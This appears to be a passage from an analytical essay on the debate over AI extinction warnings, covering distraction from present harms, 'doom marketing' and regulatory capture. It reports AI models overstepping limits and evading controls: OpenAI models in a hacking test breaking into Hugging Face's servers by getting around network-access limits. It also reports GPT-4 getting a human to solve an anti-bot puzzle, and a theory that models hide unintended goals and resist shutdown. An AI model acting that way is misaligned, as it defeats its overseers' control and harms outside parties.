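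Swoboda and colleagues say executives are prominent in the debate because of their power and resources. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, and usually played down the dangers. The signatories of the extinction statement included many academics and others with no company to protect. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms.

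Their argument that extinction warnings have not affected how companies frame the debate is weaker. They note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate output from its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and that the company withdrew the feature. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Neither example is strong evidence, because Google was responding to a scandal it could hardly ignore, and a company may like its chief executive to speculate about distant dangers while it stops employees from reporting specific ones.

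Those who dispute the charge point to California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Politicians were evidently still addressing present harms, though they might have done more without the extinction warnings.

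On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is always zero-sum and suggest that a large danger can draw attention to smaller ones. But they admit that some trade-offs exist. For example, a person worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while a person worried about losing control of AI may think this would achieve nothing. They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported."

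### A stronger version

The reconstruction makes the argument easier to defeat than it needs to be. A critic can think that extinction talk crowds out present harms without believing anything about hype, investment or self-regulation. Claims about those belong to the charges about promotion and company influence on law. Because the second premise applies only if all four effects occur, an opponent can block the conclusion by refuting any one of them.

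A more modest version of the charge would be that some institutions have a fixed capacity for AI policy, that extinction risk took up a share of it, and that much of this share would otherwise have gone to present harms. This could be true even if total attention to present harms did not fall and nobody planned the shift. Swoboda and colleagues' evidence is mostly about whether politicians and companies still deal with present harms at all, so it does little to refute this version.

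Other critics avoid the causal question and argue about priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, maintained that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It compared AI with a pandemic still under way, a war that had made nuclear attack an imminent threat, and a changing climate. It added that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments.

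This objection is about ranking, so it doesn't depend on evidence of displacement, since moving one priority up a ranking moves another down. But the statement's wording was that extinction from AI should be "a" global priority alongside others, not the first. A distant danger can also be urgent if the defenses take long enough to build. If uncontrollable AI is twenty years away and learning to control it would take twenty years, the work has to start now, even though today's systems are harmless in this respect.

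Any version of the argument also depends on how likely extinction is. Some loss of attention to other problems may be worth accepting if the danger is real and large, but even a small loss is a waste if the danger is negligible. So evidence that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms would not settle the dispute between the two camps, though it would still matter to people who take both kinds of harm seriously and have to decide what to campaign on.

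### What headlines do to people's worries

The best direct test concerns individual opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

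Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

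The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on the rating scale. The p-values in brackets measure how easily chance alone could produce an effect that large. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, a few of which would probably look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
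|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms, scale 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, scale 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, scale 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, scale 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, scale 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms, scale 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

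The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. If they had also lowered ratings of present harms, the lower four rows should show negative numbers. All but one are positive, and in Study 1 the headlines significantly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Across all the groups in Study 3, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

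The exception is the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, about a twentieth of the scale's range. The drop was just short of statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). One would expect such a drop if the distraction argument were true, since bias or job losses might well seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

The fall did not recur in Study 3, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to check the earlier results. Its estimate was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. A true fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with that interval.

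The two studies also differed in other ways. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. One of these differences might explain the change, but a chance result in Study 2 seems at least as likely. Hoes and Gilardi's title is a little stronger than their analysis, where they write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction.

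Even a perfect replication would measure only people's opinions. Participants can give every harm the top rating, whereas a legislator with limited time for hearings has to choose among them. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, while a government's agenda forms over years through lobbying, appointments and repeated coverage. Extinction warnings could change what a minister does without changing any voter's mind, for instance if they lead the minister to invite one set of experts to a meeting and leave out another. And by February 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of such warnings, so the experiments tested only the effect of a few more.

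Narayanan nevertheless responded to the study by publicly conceding that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In 2023 he had said that the pause letter would make present harms harder to tackle. He distinguished people's opinions from the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had not borne out the fear about coalitions either, citing Biden's executive order as an example.

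### Searches, grants and news coverage

The evidence on institutions is much thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on indicators collected in late 2023 by Grunewald, an AI governance researcher whose sympathies are closer to the safety camp. Google searches for most ethics scholars and organizations held steady or rose after extinction became a news story that spring. Bender, Narayanan and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grunewald also estimated how search interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in copyright appeared to fall, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, appeared to rise.

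Foundations also continued to fund work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, also a large increase. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work.

Grunewald considered each of these indicators weak, and they cover only a few months. They are evidence against a sudden collapse of interest in AI ethics, which few critics had predicted, but they don't show whether interest would have grown faster without the extinction warnings. The grants are probably the most informative, because foundations like Ford do not share a budget with the donors who pay for most AI safety research. In private philanthropy, safety would displace ethics only if a donor switched from ethics to safety, or a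 new donor chose safety over ethics.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found societal risks in 50.6 percent of the AI news articles it sampled from around the world, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent, and existential risks in 7.24 percent. The shares for all categories total more than 100 percent, so some articles covered several kinds of risk. These figures suggest that extinction has not crowded all other risks out of the news. But environmental risks, which Bender and her co-authors put first in 2021, appeared in only 1.86 percent of articles.

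The mix of AI risks that readers see may also vary by outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares American outlets by political leaning. Misinformation made up about a fifth of the coverage in both left- and right-leaning outlets. Within another category of risk, however, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or extinction. Neither study can show what editors would have printed instead.

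### Summits and laws

The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from international meetings. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the risks governments discuss. It attributes the gap to a focus on technical safety and catastrophe in two 2023 initiatives, the British government's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process.

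To show what was missing, they reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of large general-purpose models and sorted these into 14 categories. The categories cover effects on individuals, society and the biosphere, including discrimination, privacy violations, and the extraction of labor and natural resources. Bias and discrimination made up a substantial part of the literature, so researchers, at least, had not lost interest in them.

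The review documents only the research side of the gap. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not sort the governments' agendas into the same categories, so they did not measure how much the agendas left out. Their main database search also ended in July 2023, four months before the summit. Such a gap could also have other causes, such as ministers' preference for subjects that don't require them to introduce regulation soon.

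The summit's program does support the critics, though. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with the misuse of advanced AI, unpredictable leaps in its abilities and loss of control over it. The fourth covered everything else, from elections to discrimination. A two-day meeting has a fixed number of sessions, so topics did compete for time, and extinction risk and related dangers got most of it. The British government had said in advance that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this natural, since climate summits also give priority to global warming over habitat loss. But that defense works only if governments deal with present harms elsewhere.

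Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this study with Hoes and Gilardi's and consider the question unresolved. They think the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but don't settle the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Their co-author Chatila had signed the pause letter.

Later events provide a rough test of this charge. If extinction risk had been taking attention from present harms, those harms should have received more attention when governments lost interest in extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risks at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It supports the shift for now, on the grounds that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent.

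Present harms do not seem to have gained the attention that extinction warnings lost. A few weeks before the Paris summit, Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rules for the most powerful models and its provisions on civil rights and workers. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In both countries, both camps lost influence with governments that were more interested in economic growth and national security. This is only one episode, and in America it followed a change of president, but it suggests that the two camps were competing for politicians' attention more with those priorities than with each other.

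California is a better place to look for competition over legislators' time, because its legislature considers many AI bills every year. In 2025 it found time to pass one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, one on companion chatbots, and one to limit employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. Newsom signed the first two and vetoed the third, objecting in his veto message to the broad restrictions it would place on employers. Business opposition is enough to explain this result, though it also fits the distraction argument, since labor advocates lost in the same year that extinction-risk advocates won.

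## The charge that extinction warnings advertise the product

Marcus's complaint that each new warning brings the AI companies more money is one version of a wider charge that talk of extinction works as advertising. According to this charge, when a company says its AI system could end humanity, people conclude that the system must be immensely powerful. Investors then put in money, customers subscribe and governments sign contracts, partly because they fear being left out. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, calls this "doom marketing."

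Showing that a technology is dangerous doesn't show that it is valuable. A virus can kill millions of people and be useless in an office. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology that can wipe out civilization can surely handle a few work emails. This is poor logic, but some buyers may reason that way. Others don't need to, since an investor bets on what the technology will become, and an official may want it because a rival country could get it first.

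In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of such harm. That result gives a little support to the middle part of this account, but people can think AI is more dangerous without wanting to pay for it.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" for this idea in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype," a phrase the writer Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel was writing about critics of technology, not its sellers, and specifically about critics who accept a company's account of what its product can do but call the product terrible instead of wonderful. Suppose a company claims that its hiring software can read an applicant's character from a video. A critic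 who warns that employers will soon know everyone's character repeats the company's claim, while one who tests the software and finds that it can't read character disputes it.

By this definition, people on either side of the dispute can produce criti-hype, even in good faith and without pay. Whether a criticism counts as criti-hype also depends on what the technology can do, since the alarmed critic would be right if the software could read character.

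Bender and Hanna (2023), in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, made a similar case about extinction. Alex Hanna is a sociologist and DAIR's director of research. In the revised version that Scientific American printed in February 2024, they argue that corporate laboratories publish reports that outsiders can't reproduce, "AI doomers" cite this "junk science" as evidence that machines may go rogue, and regulators end up attending to imaginary scenarios. Their examples include a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4 and OpenAI's own report that the model could solve problems absent from its training data. They object that nobody could check OpenAI's claim because the company would not describe the data.

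The institute's pause letter had cited both companies' documents for its premise that AI was becoming human-competitive. Its warning therefore relied on the sellers' claims about their own product, so the pattern the critics describe did occur at least once.

Bender and Hanna (2025) make the argument at book length in *The AI Con*. They open with a late 2023 forum on AI where Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest for a "p(doom)," the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy presented as mathematics, and call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and its makers. They define hype as inflating something that people must buy or invest in early or else miss out. An extinction warning largely fits this definition because it presents AI as the most powerful technology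 in history, which investors would not want to miss.

The critics are less clear about whether the companies mean to deceive. The words "con" and "ruse" imply that they do, but Bender and Hanna also write that sellers sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, and that what matters is that it lets them sell the product. This weaker claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing what executives privately think, though it still depends on the product being much less capable than its makers say.

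### The Coxon resignation

The charge got its largest audience in September 2026 through Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose television interview Marcus had criticized. Coxon worked on the initial training of language models. According to TechSpot, he spent three years at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic only that July. On September 8 he announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that he was 27 and quit the industry altogether.

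Coxon anticipated this charge in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent system. Coxon's post soon had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

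Others had said much the same for years. Merchant suggests that this warning spread because the companies had become far richer since 2023, the public had seen more of how they behave, and a series of news stories in 2026 had described AI models escaping their makers' control.

Seymour calls the episode criti-hype but does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. In his account, sincere fear can help a business by justifying its existence and its need for money, rather than by inspiring awe. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, and that less careful people will build it anyway, has a reason to build it first. Seymour points out that OpenAI's founders gave this kind of reason in 2015, when they set out to compete with DeepMind.

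Seymour also disputes the theory that training may leave a system with a goal its makers never intended, and that the system would then have reason to hide the goal and resist shutdown. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He thinks researchers who speak of its goals are describing regularities in its output, and that people who issue the warnings mistake these regularities for causes that could generate further goals. But he grants that talk of goals predicts a model's behavior well in a range of tests. That is a large concession, because a system that reliably acts as if it had a goal can do damage whether or not it has one.

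The science writer Philip Ball blames journalists as well as the industry. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), published in Prospect that October, he complains that reporters hardly asked why Coxon and Hubinger should know, and assumed that the people who make a technology understand it best. He thinks Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the men now seem to believe it. A few weeks earlier, he had argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the industry makes a commentator less reliable.

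Ball has a point about expertise, since training language models gives a person no special knowledge of how armies, markets or governments would respond to a dangerous one. But employees usually benefit from calling their company's product safe, so a job at Anthropic would not obviously bias someone toward predicting that Anthropic may kill everybody. Ball also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable."

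In a November interview with the journalist Gil Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru said the billionaires' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She said the companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" with stock market listings and defense contracts in view, then added that they were using it as an excuse not to list their shares. The companies could have used the rhetoric first for one plan and then for the other. But if her explanation fits both listing and not listing, nothing the companies do about their shares can count against it.

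Coxon wrote in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but voice the same fear in private. If accurate, this counts against the advertising charge, because people who used doom to sell a product would presumably do the reverse. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Both men are insiders describing their colleagues, so a skeptic could reasonably doubt their accounts.

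### Invented dangers and publicized ones

People who call the warnings marketing may mean that the companies invent the dangers, or that they publicize real dangers because it pays. Bender and Hanna make the first claim when they write of "imaginary scenarios." Serazio makes only the second. He thinks the risks can be real and the warnings can still help with a trillion-dollar stock market listing, "intentional or not."

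A company can also tell a true story and leave something out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's tests and failures, contains an often repeated account of how the model got a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep machines out. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention the prompts and interventions people used to help the model. Companies write these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that they make a product sound scary because this is "the best advertising money can't buy." The complaint about the omission is fair, because readers will think the model less resourceful if they know that people steered it.

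Other cases are harder to explain as publicity. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer in 2023. Seymour argues in a longer version of his essay, *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), that nothing went rogue, because OpenAI had designed the setup for hacking. But by his own account, the models worked out for themselves that Hugging Face held the answers to their tasks, then got around the limits on their network access. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the theory of a marketing stunt "ridiculous," because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and had to deal with law enforcement. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the attack.

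### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can test whether a model is as good at hacking as its maker says, which they can't do with a warning of human extinction. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to selected organizations for use in securing their software. According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), the company said that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences of its spread could be severe. Tech Policy Lab records that Bender told the BBC that spring that alarms like this were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power."

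There were early signs that she might be right. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal reported that security experts were less alarmed than governments, and that some thought the wider reaction was overblown. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, had helped raise the alarm with an explanatory video. He later put the odds that people had exaggerated the model's abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (Wiblin).

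In June, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues reviewed the public evidence for the research group Epoch AI in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Skeptics had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, though GPT-5.5's launch had caused no comparable alarm. The review distinguished finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. They judged Mythos Preview's improvement in writing exploits to be real and large, about seven months ahead of the previous trend and well beyond GPT-5.5.

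It was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Reports of new vulnerabilities had jumped after Anthropic gave its partners the model, but so had spending on the search, which would have turned up more flaws even if the model were no better than earlier tools.

Government tests agree with the favorable half of that verdict. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that such abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and a new Claude Mythos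 became the first model to clear all of the institute's simulated attacks. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which have no model to sell, also issued a warning about AI and hacking in June, according to Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

The claim that the danger is invented is mostly wrong for hacking, though Anthropic may have overstated how much Mythos Preview added to the search for flaws. The results also bear on Bender and Hanna's comparison of language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that people shake for an answer. They had reason to complain in 2023 that nobody could tell whether GPT-4 had solved a problem or had seen it in training, but that complaint doesn't apply to a software flaw that nobody had found before the model did. A model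 may still lack understanding in Bender's sense, but this has turned out to be a poor guide to what it can do.

Some critics on the left had already warned against relying on the claim that AI is overrated. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, call this approach "dangerously inadequate" because it misses what the technology is doing to workers and to people who lose visas after an AI tool flags their speech. Arguments against AI companies that assume their products are weak lose force as the products improve, unlike arguments about who controls the products and who bears the damage.

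Anthropic may still have profited from the warning. An accurate claim about a product's power advertises it better than a false one, and a hacking tool's danger is nearly the same as its usefulness, since it can find the same flaws for attackers and for the software's owners. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that major companies and governments were "clamoring" for access to such models, to learn what attackers would soon have. On June 9, two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. A company might restrict a model for two months to give others time to repair their software or to create demand, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the restriction alone.

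Skill at hacking also does not show that AI will kill everyone, so a company can be right about hacking and still be wrong about extinction. To kill everyone, a system would also have to act against human wishes, keep doing so when people tried to stop it, and find a way to kill even people who live far from any computer. Hacking ability would help with parts of this, for instance by letting a system copy itself to other machines. It therefore removes one reason for thinking extinction impossible, but the AI Security Institute's tests of break-ins do not establish whether AI could or would take the other steps.

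### Whether the warnings bring in money

The critics' evidence about money is mostly that AI companies have prospered while issuing warnings. Seymour observes that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" valuations and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (May 2026) likewise sets the company's regular warnings beside the tens of billions of dollars it then took in. This shows that a company can warn of catastrophe and still raise money, but not that the warnings helped, because Anthropic was also selling software that many people wanted. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has also prospered, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has criticized talk of doom.

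Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In such commercials, AI organizes a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. So companies do not seem to think that warnings of extinction would sell subscriptions to households. Serazio argues that people will let AI into their lives only if they believe it is good enough, and that doomsday talk also encourages this belief. If so, such talk is probably more effective with investors and governments, who care more about what AI may become.

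A researcher could measure the effect by comparing what investors paid before and after a prominent warning that came without product news. Coxon's resignation would be a reasonable candidate, although private companies' shares trade too rarely for a clear comparison. A researcher could also run an experiment that shows a warning to some corporate buyers but not others, then asks both groups what they would spend. Without such evidence, the claim that the warnings bring in money is plausible but unproven.

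### Replies to the charge

The most common reply is that many who give the warnings have nothing to sell. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* lists several who remain worried, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Bengio and Russell are professors, and Coxon gave up a career in one of the best-paid industries in the world. Former employees can keep shares, so leaving does not always end a financial interest, but a company is unlikely to rely on resignations in protest to promote its product.

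This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are lies, but a poor one to Serazio, because a company benefits more from praise by someone it doesn't pay. When a Nobel laureate who doesn't work at Google says that AI may overpower humanity, the warning may well impress viewers with Google's product more than any commercial could.

The warnings are also older than the products. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and had no chatbot to promote. Gebru herself recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he did not worry about climate change instead, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. The fear therefore can't have begun as an advertisement for ChatGPT. But Musk and others founded OpenAI that same year, partly because of this fear, and donors gave it money before it had anything to sell. A belief that began honestly can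 later become useful to a business, which then has a reason to keep repeating it.

Finally, the warnings invite restrictions, which sellers usually try to avoid. By early May 2026, according to Insurance Journal, the White House was considering rules on the release of new models after the alarm over Mythos Preview. Coxon resigned amid a push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the case for restriction in its title. Eight days before Jacobin ran Seymour's essay, it published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which the journalist Garrison Lovely treats the existential risks as real and wants to manage them by taking on the industry's concentrated power. Even Merchant, who doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, thinks the idea may help the movement against the companies.

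Bender and Hanna are not persuaded by such allies. In May, after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's existential threat that included Tegmark, they devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), to what they called his "descent into doomerism." They could be right by Vinsel's definition, since opponents of the industry can also repeat its claims. But in September Sanders introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. An investor who believes his warnings must weigh the prospect of a more powerful product against the chance that Congress will ban it, and could reasonably pay either more or less for the shares.

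## The charge that extinction warnings help companies escape regulation and blame

Many AI ethics scholars expect executives' warnings about superintelligent AI to lead to measures that are easier on their companies than a ban, which would hurt them. An executive who tells legislators what the danger is can also suggest the remedy, and may choose one that suits the business, such as a license that small rivals can't afford, a threshold that exempts everything already on sale, or a promise nobody can enforce. The warnings may also shift blame away from the companies. When people say that an AI system "went rogue," they blame the machine, and the company that built it can seem like another victim.

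### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep out competitors more effectively than any company can. Alexander considers the AI version of this the most popular cynical theory about the executives' warnings. The theory is that if the product is unsafe, perhaps governments should trust only a few big, well-connected companies with it and ban everyone else.

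An industry can also use its influence to get weak rules, or none. A company that wants protection from rivals has reason to support strict, expensive rules, while one that wants to be left alone has reason to fight them and offer voluntary promises instead. If critics call both capture without saying which they mean, almost nothing a company does could count as evidence against the charge.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would leave AI unregulated, weaken the rules, or overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. When asked how companies exert influence, they mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academic research in 10. Agenda-setting is roughly what the ethics scholars describe, since whoever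 defines the problem is better placed to propose the solution. But the interviews record what the experts believed about industry influence and don't measure how often it worked.

Campaigners can contribute to capture without knowing it. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that a moral movement and a business may support the same law for different reasons. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them out of conviction, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. Extinction-risk advocates could likewise help AI companies in good faith if both want the same rules.

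In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's comparison to argue against AI regulation, casting worried campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. Conservative media also made the charge in September 2026. *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026) quotes the journalist of that name accusing the people behind the alarm of wanting to "keep anybody else out for decades to come." Andreessen concludes that governments should leave AI alone, while Gebru wants them to hold the companies to the law. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so an accusation of regulatory capture can serve a business interest too.

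### The White House standards

On September 29, 2026, after executives had warned of catastrophe for weeks, the heads of several AI companies met President Trump and agreed to voluntary safety standards. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to prevent hacking. Outsiders would evaluate the models, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the company's controls.

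Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the executives had drafted the list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other," but announced no means of enforcing it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also supported building data centers quickly despite local concerns and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

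Two days later, Gebru gave an interview to Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that executives such as Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws." Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, also quotes the phrase "a ploy for regulatory capture."

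She explained how she thinks this works in a longer interview, 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁：别让“模型失控”成为企业免责的理由* (2026), which the Shanghai news site The Paper published on October 10. The title ends with a call not to let runaway models become the companies' excuse. In her account, when an executive tells a government that his own model frightens him, he is also telling officials that they would not want a rival to have one, so they hesitate to put obstacles in his way. She called the signing a performance and said self-regulation was just what the companies wanted. She also objected to the executives' phrase "slowing down AI," because it implies that AI can only develop toward ever larger models and that the only choice is how fast.

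Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had made a related argument the day before the signing. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, Ringer (2026) accuses the companies of wanting people to believe that their tools may destroy humanity of their own volition. That belief makes testing the tools seem the obvious response, and their makers know most about testing them. But if the danger comes from what the companies decide to build, a government would have to restrict those decisions.

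The standards fit these descriptions well, because executives who had warned of the danger helped write them and cannot be penalized for ignoring them. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes investors and founders as "ebullient" about the White House's approach.

It is less clear that the extinction warnings caused this. Trump already opposed federal legislation, as Duball notes, and Congress was at an impasse, so the likely alternative to voluntary standards was no standards. Meta and Nvidia got the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI, although Nvidia's chief executive has criticized talk of doom, so a company evidently did not need to warn of extinction to be allowed to police itself. The warnings may still have mattered by building public pressure that a signing ceremony could relieve.

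Alarm about AI had also left the companies with somewhat less freedom. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune in July 2026 that the White House had abandoned the hands-off approach it took in 2025 as models became more useful to hackers.

The standards also didn't excuse anyone from existing law, and California sued OpenAI seven weeks later. Gebru would have a stronger case if Congress overrode state laws on AI or gave developers immunity from lawsuits. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told a House committee in December 2025 that Congress was under pressure to do both. Duball points out that Trump's list of the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which protects consumers.

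Alexander thinks Amodei's past opinions refute the capture theory. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said publicly that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety instead of racing. He also hired a policy adviser, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. This is good evidence that Amodei's fear of a race is sincere and older than his company. But a sincere executive can still write rules that suit him, and a coalition of the leading laboratories is close to what people who fear capture have in mind.

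### What the companies lobbied for

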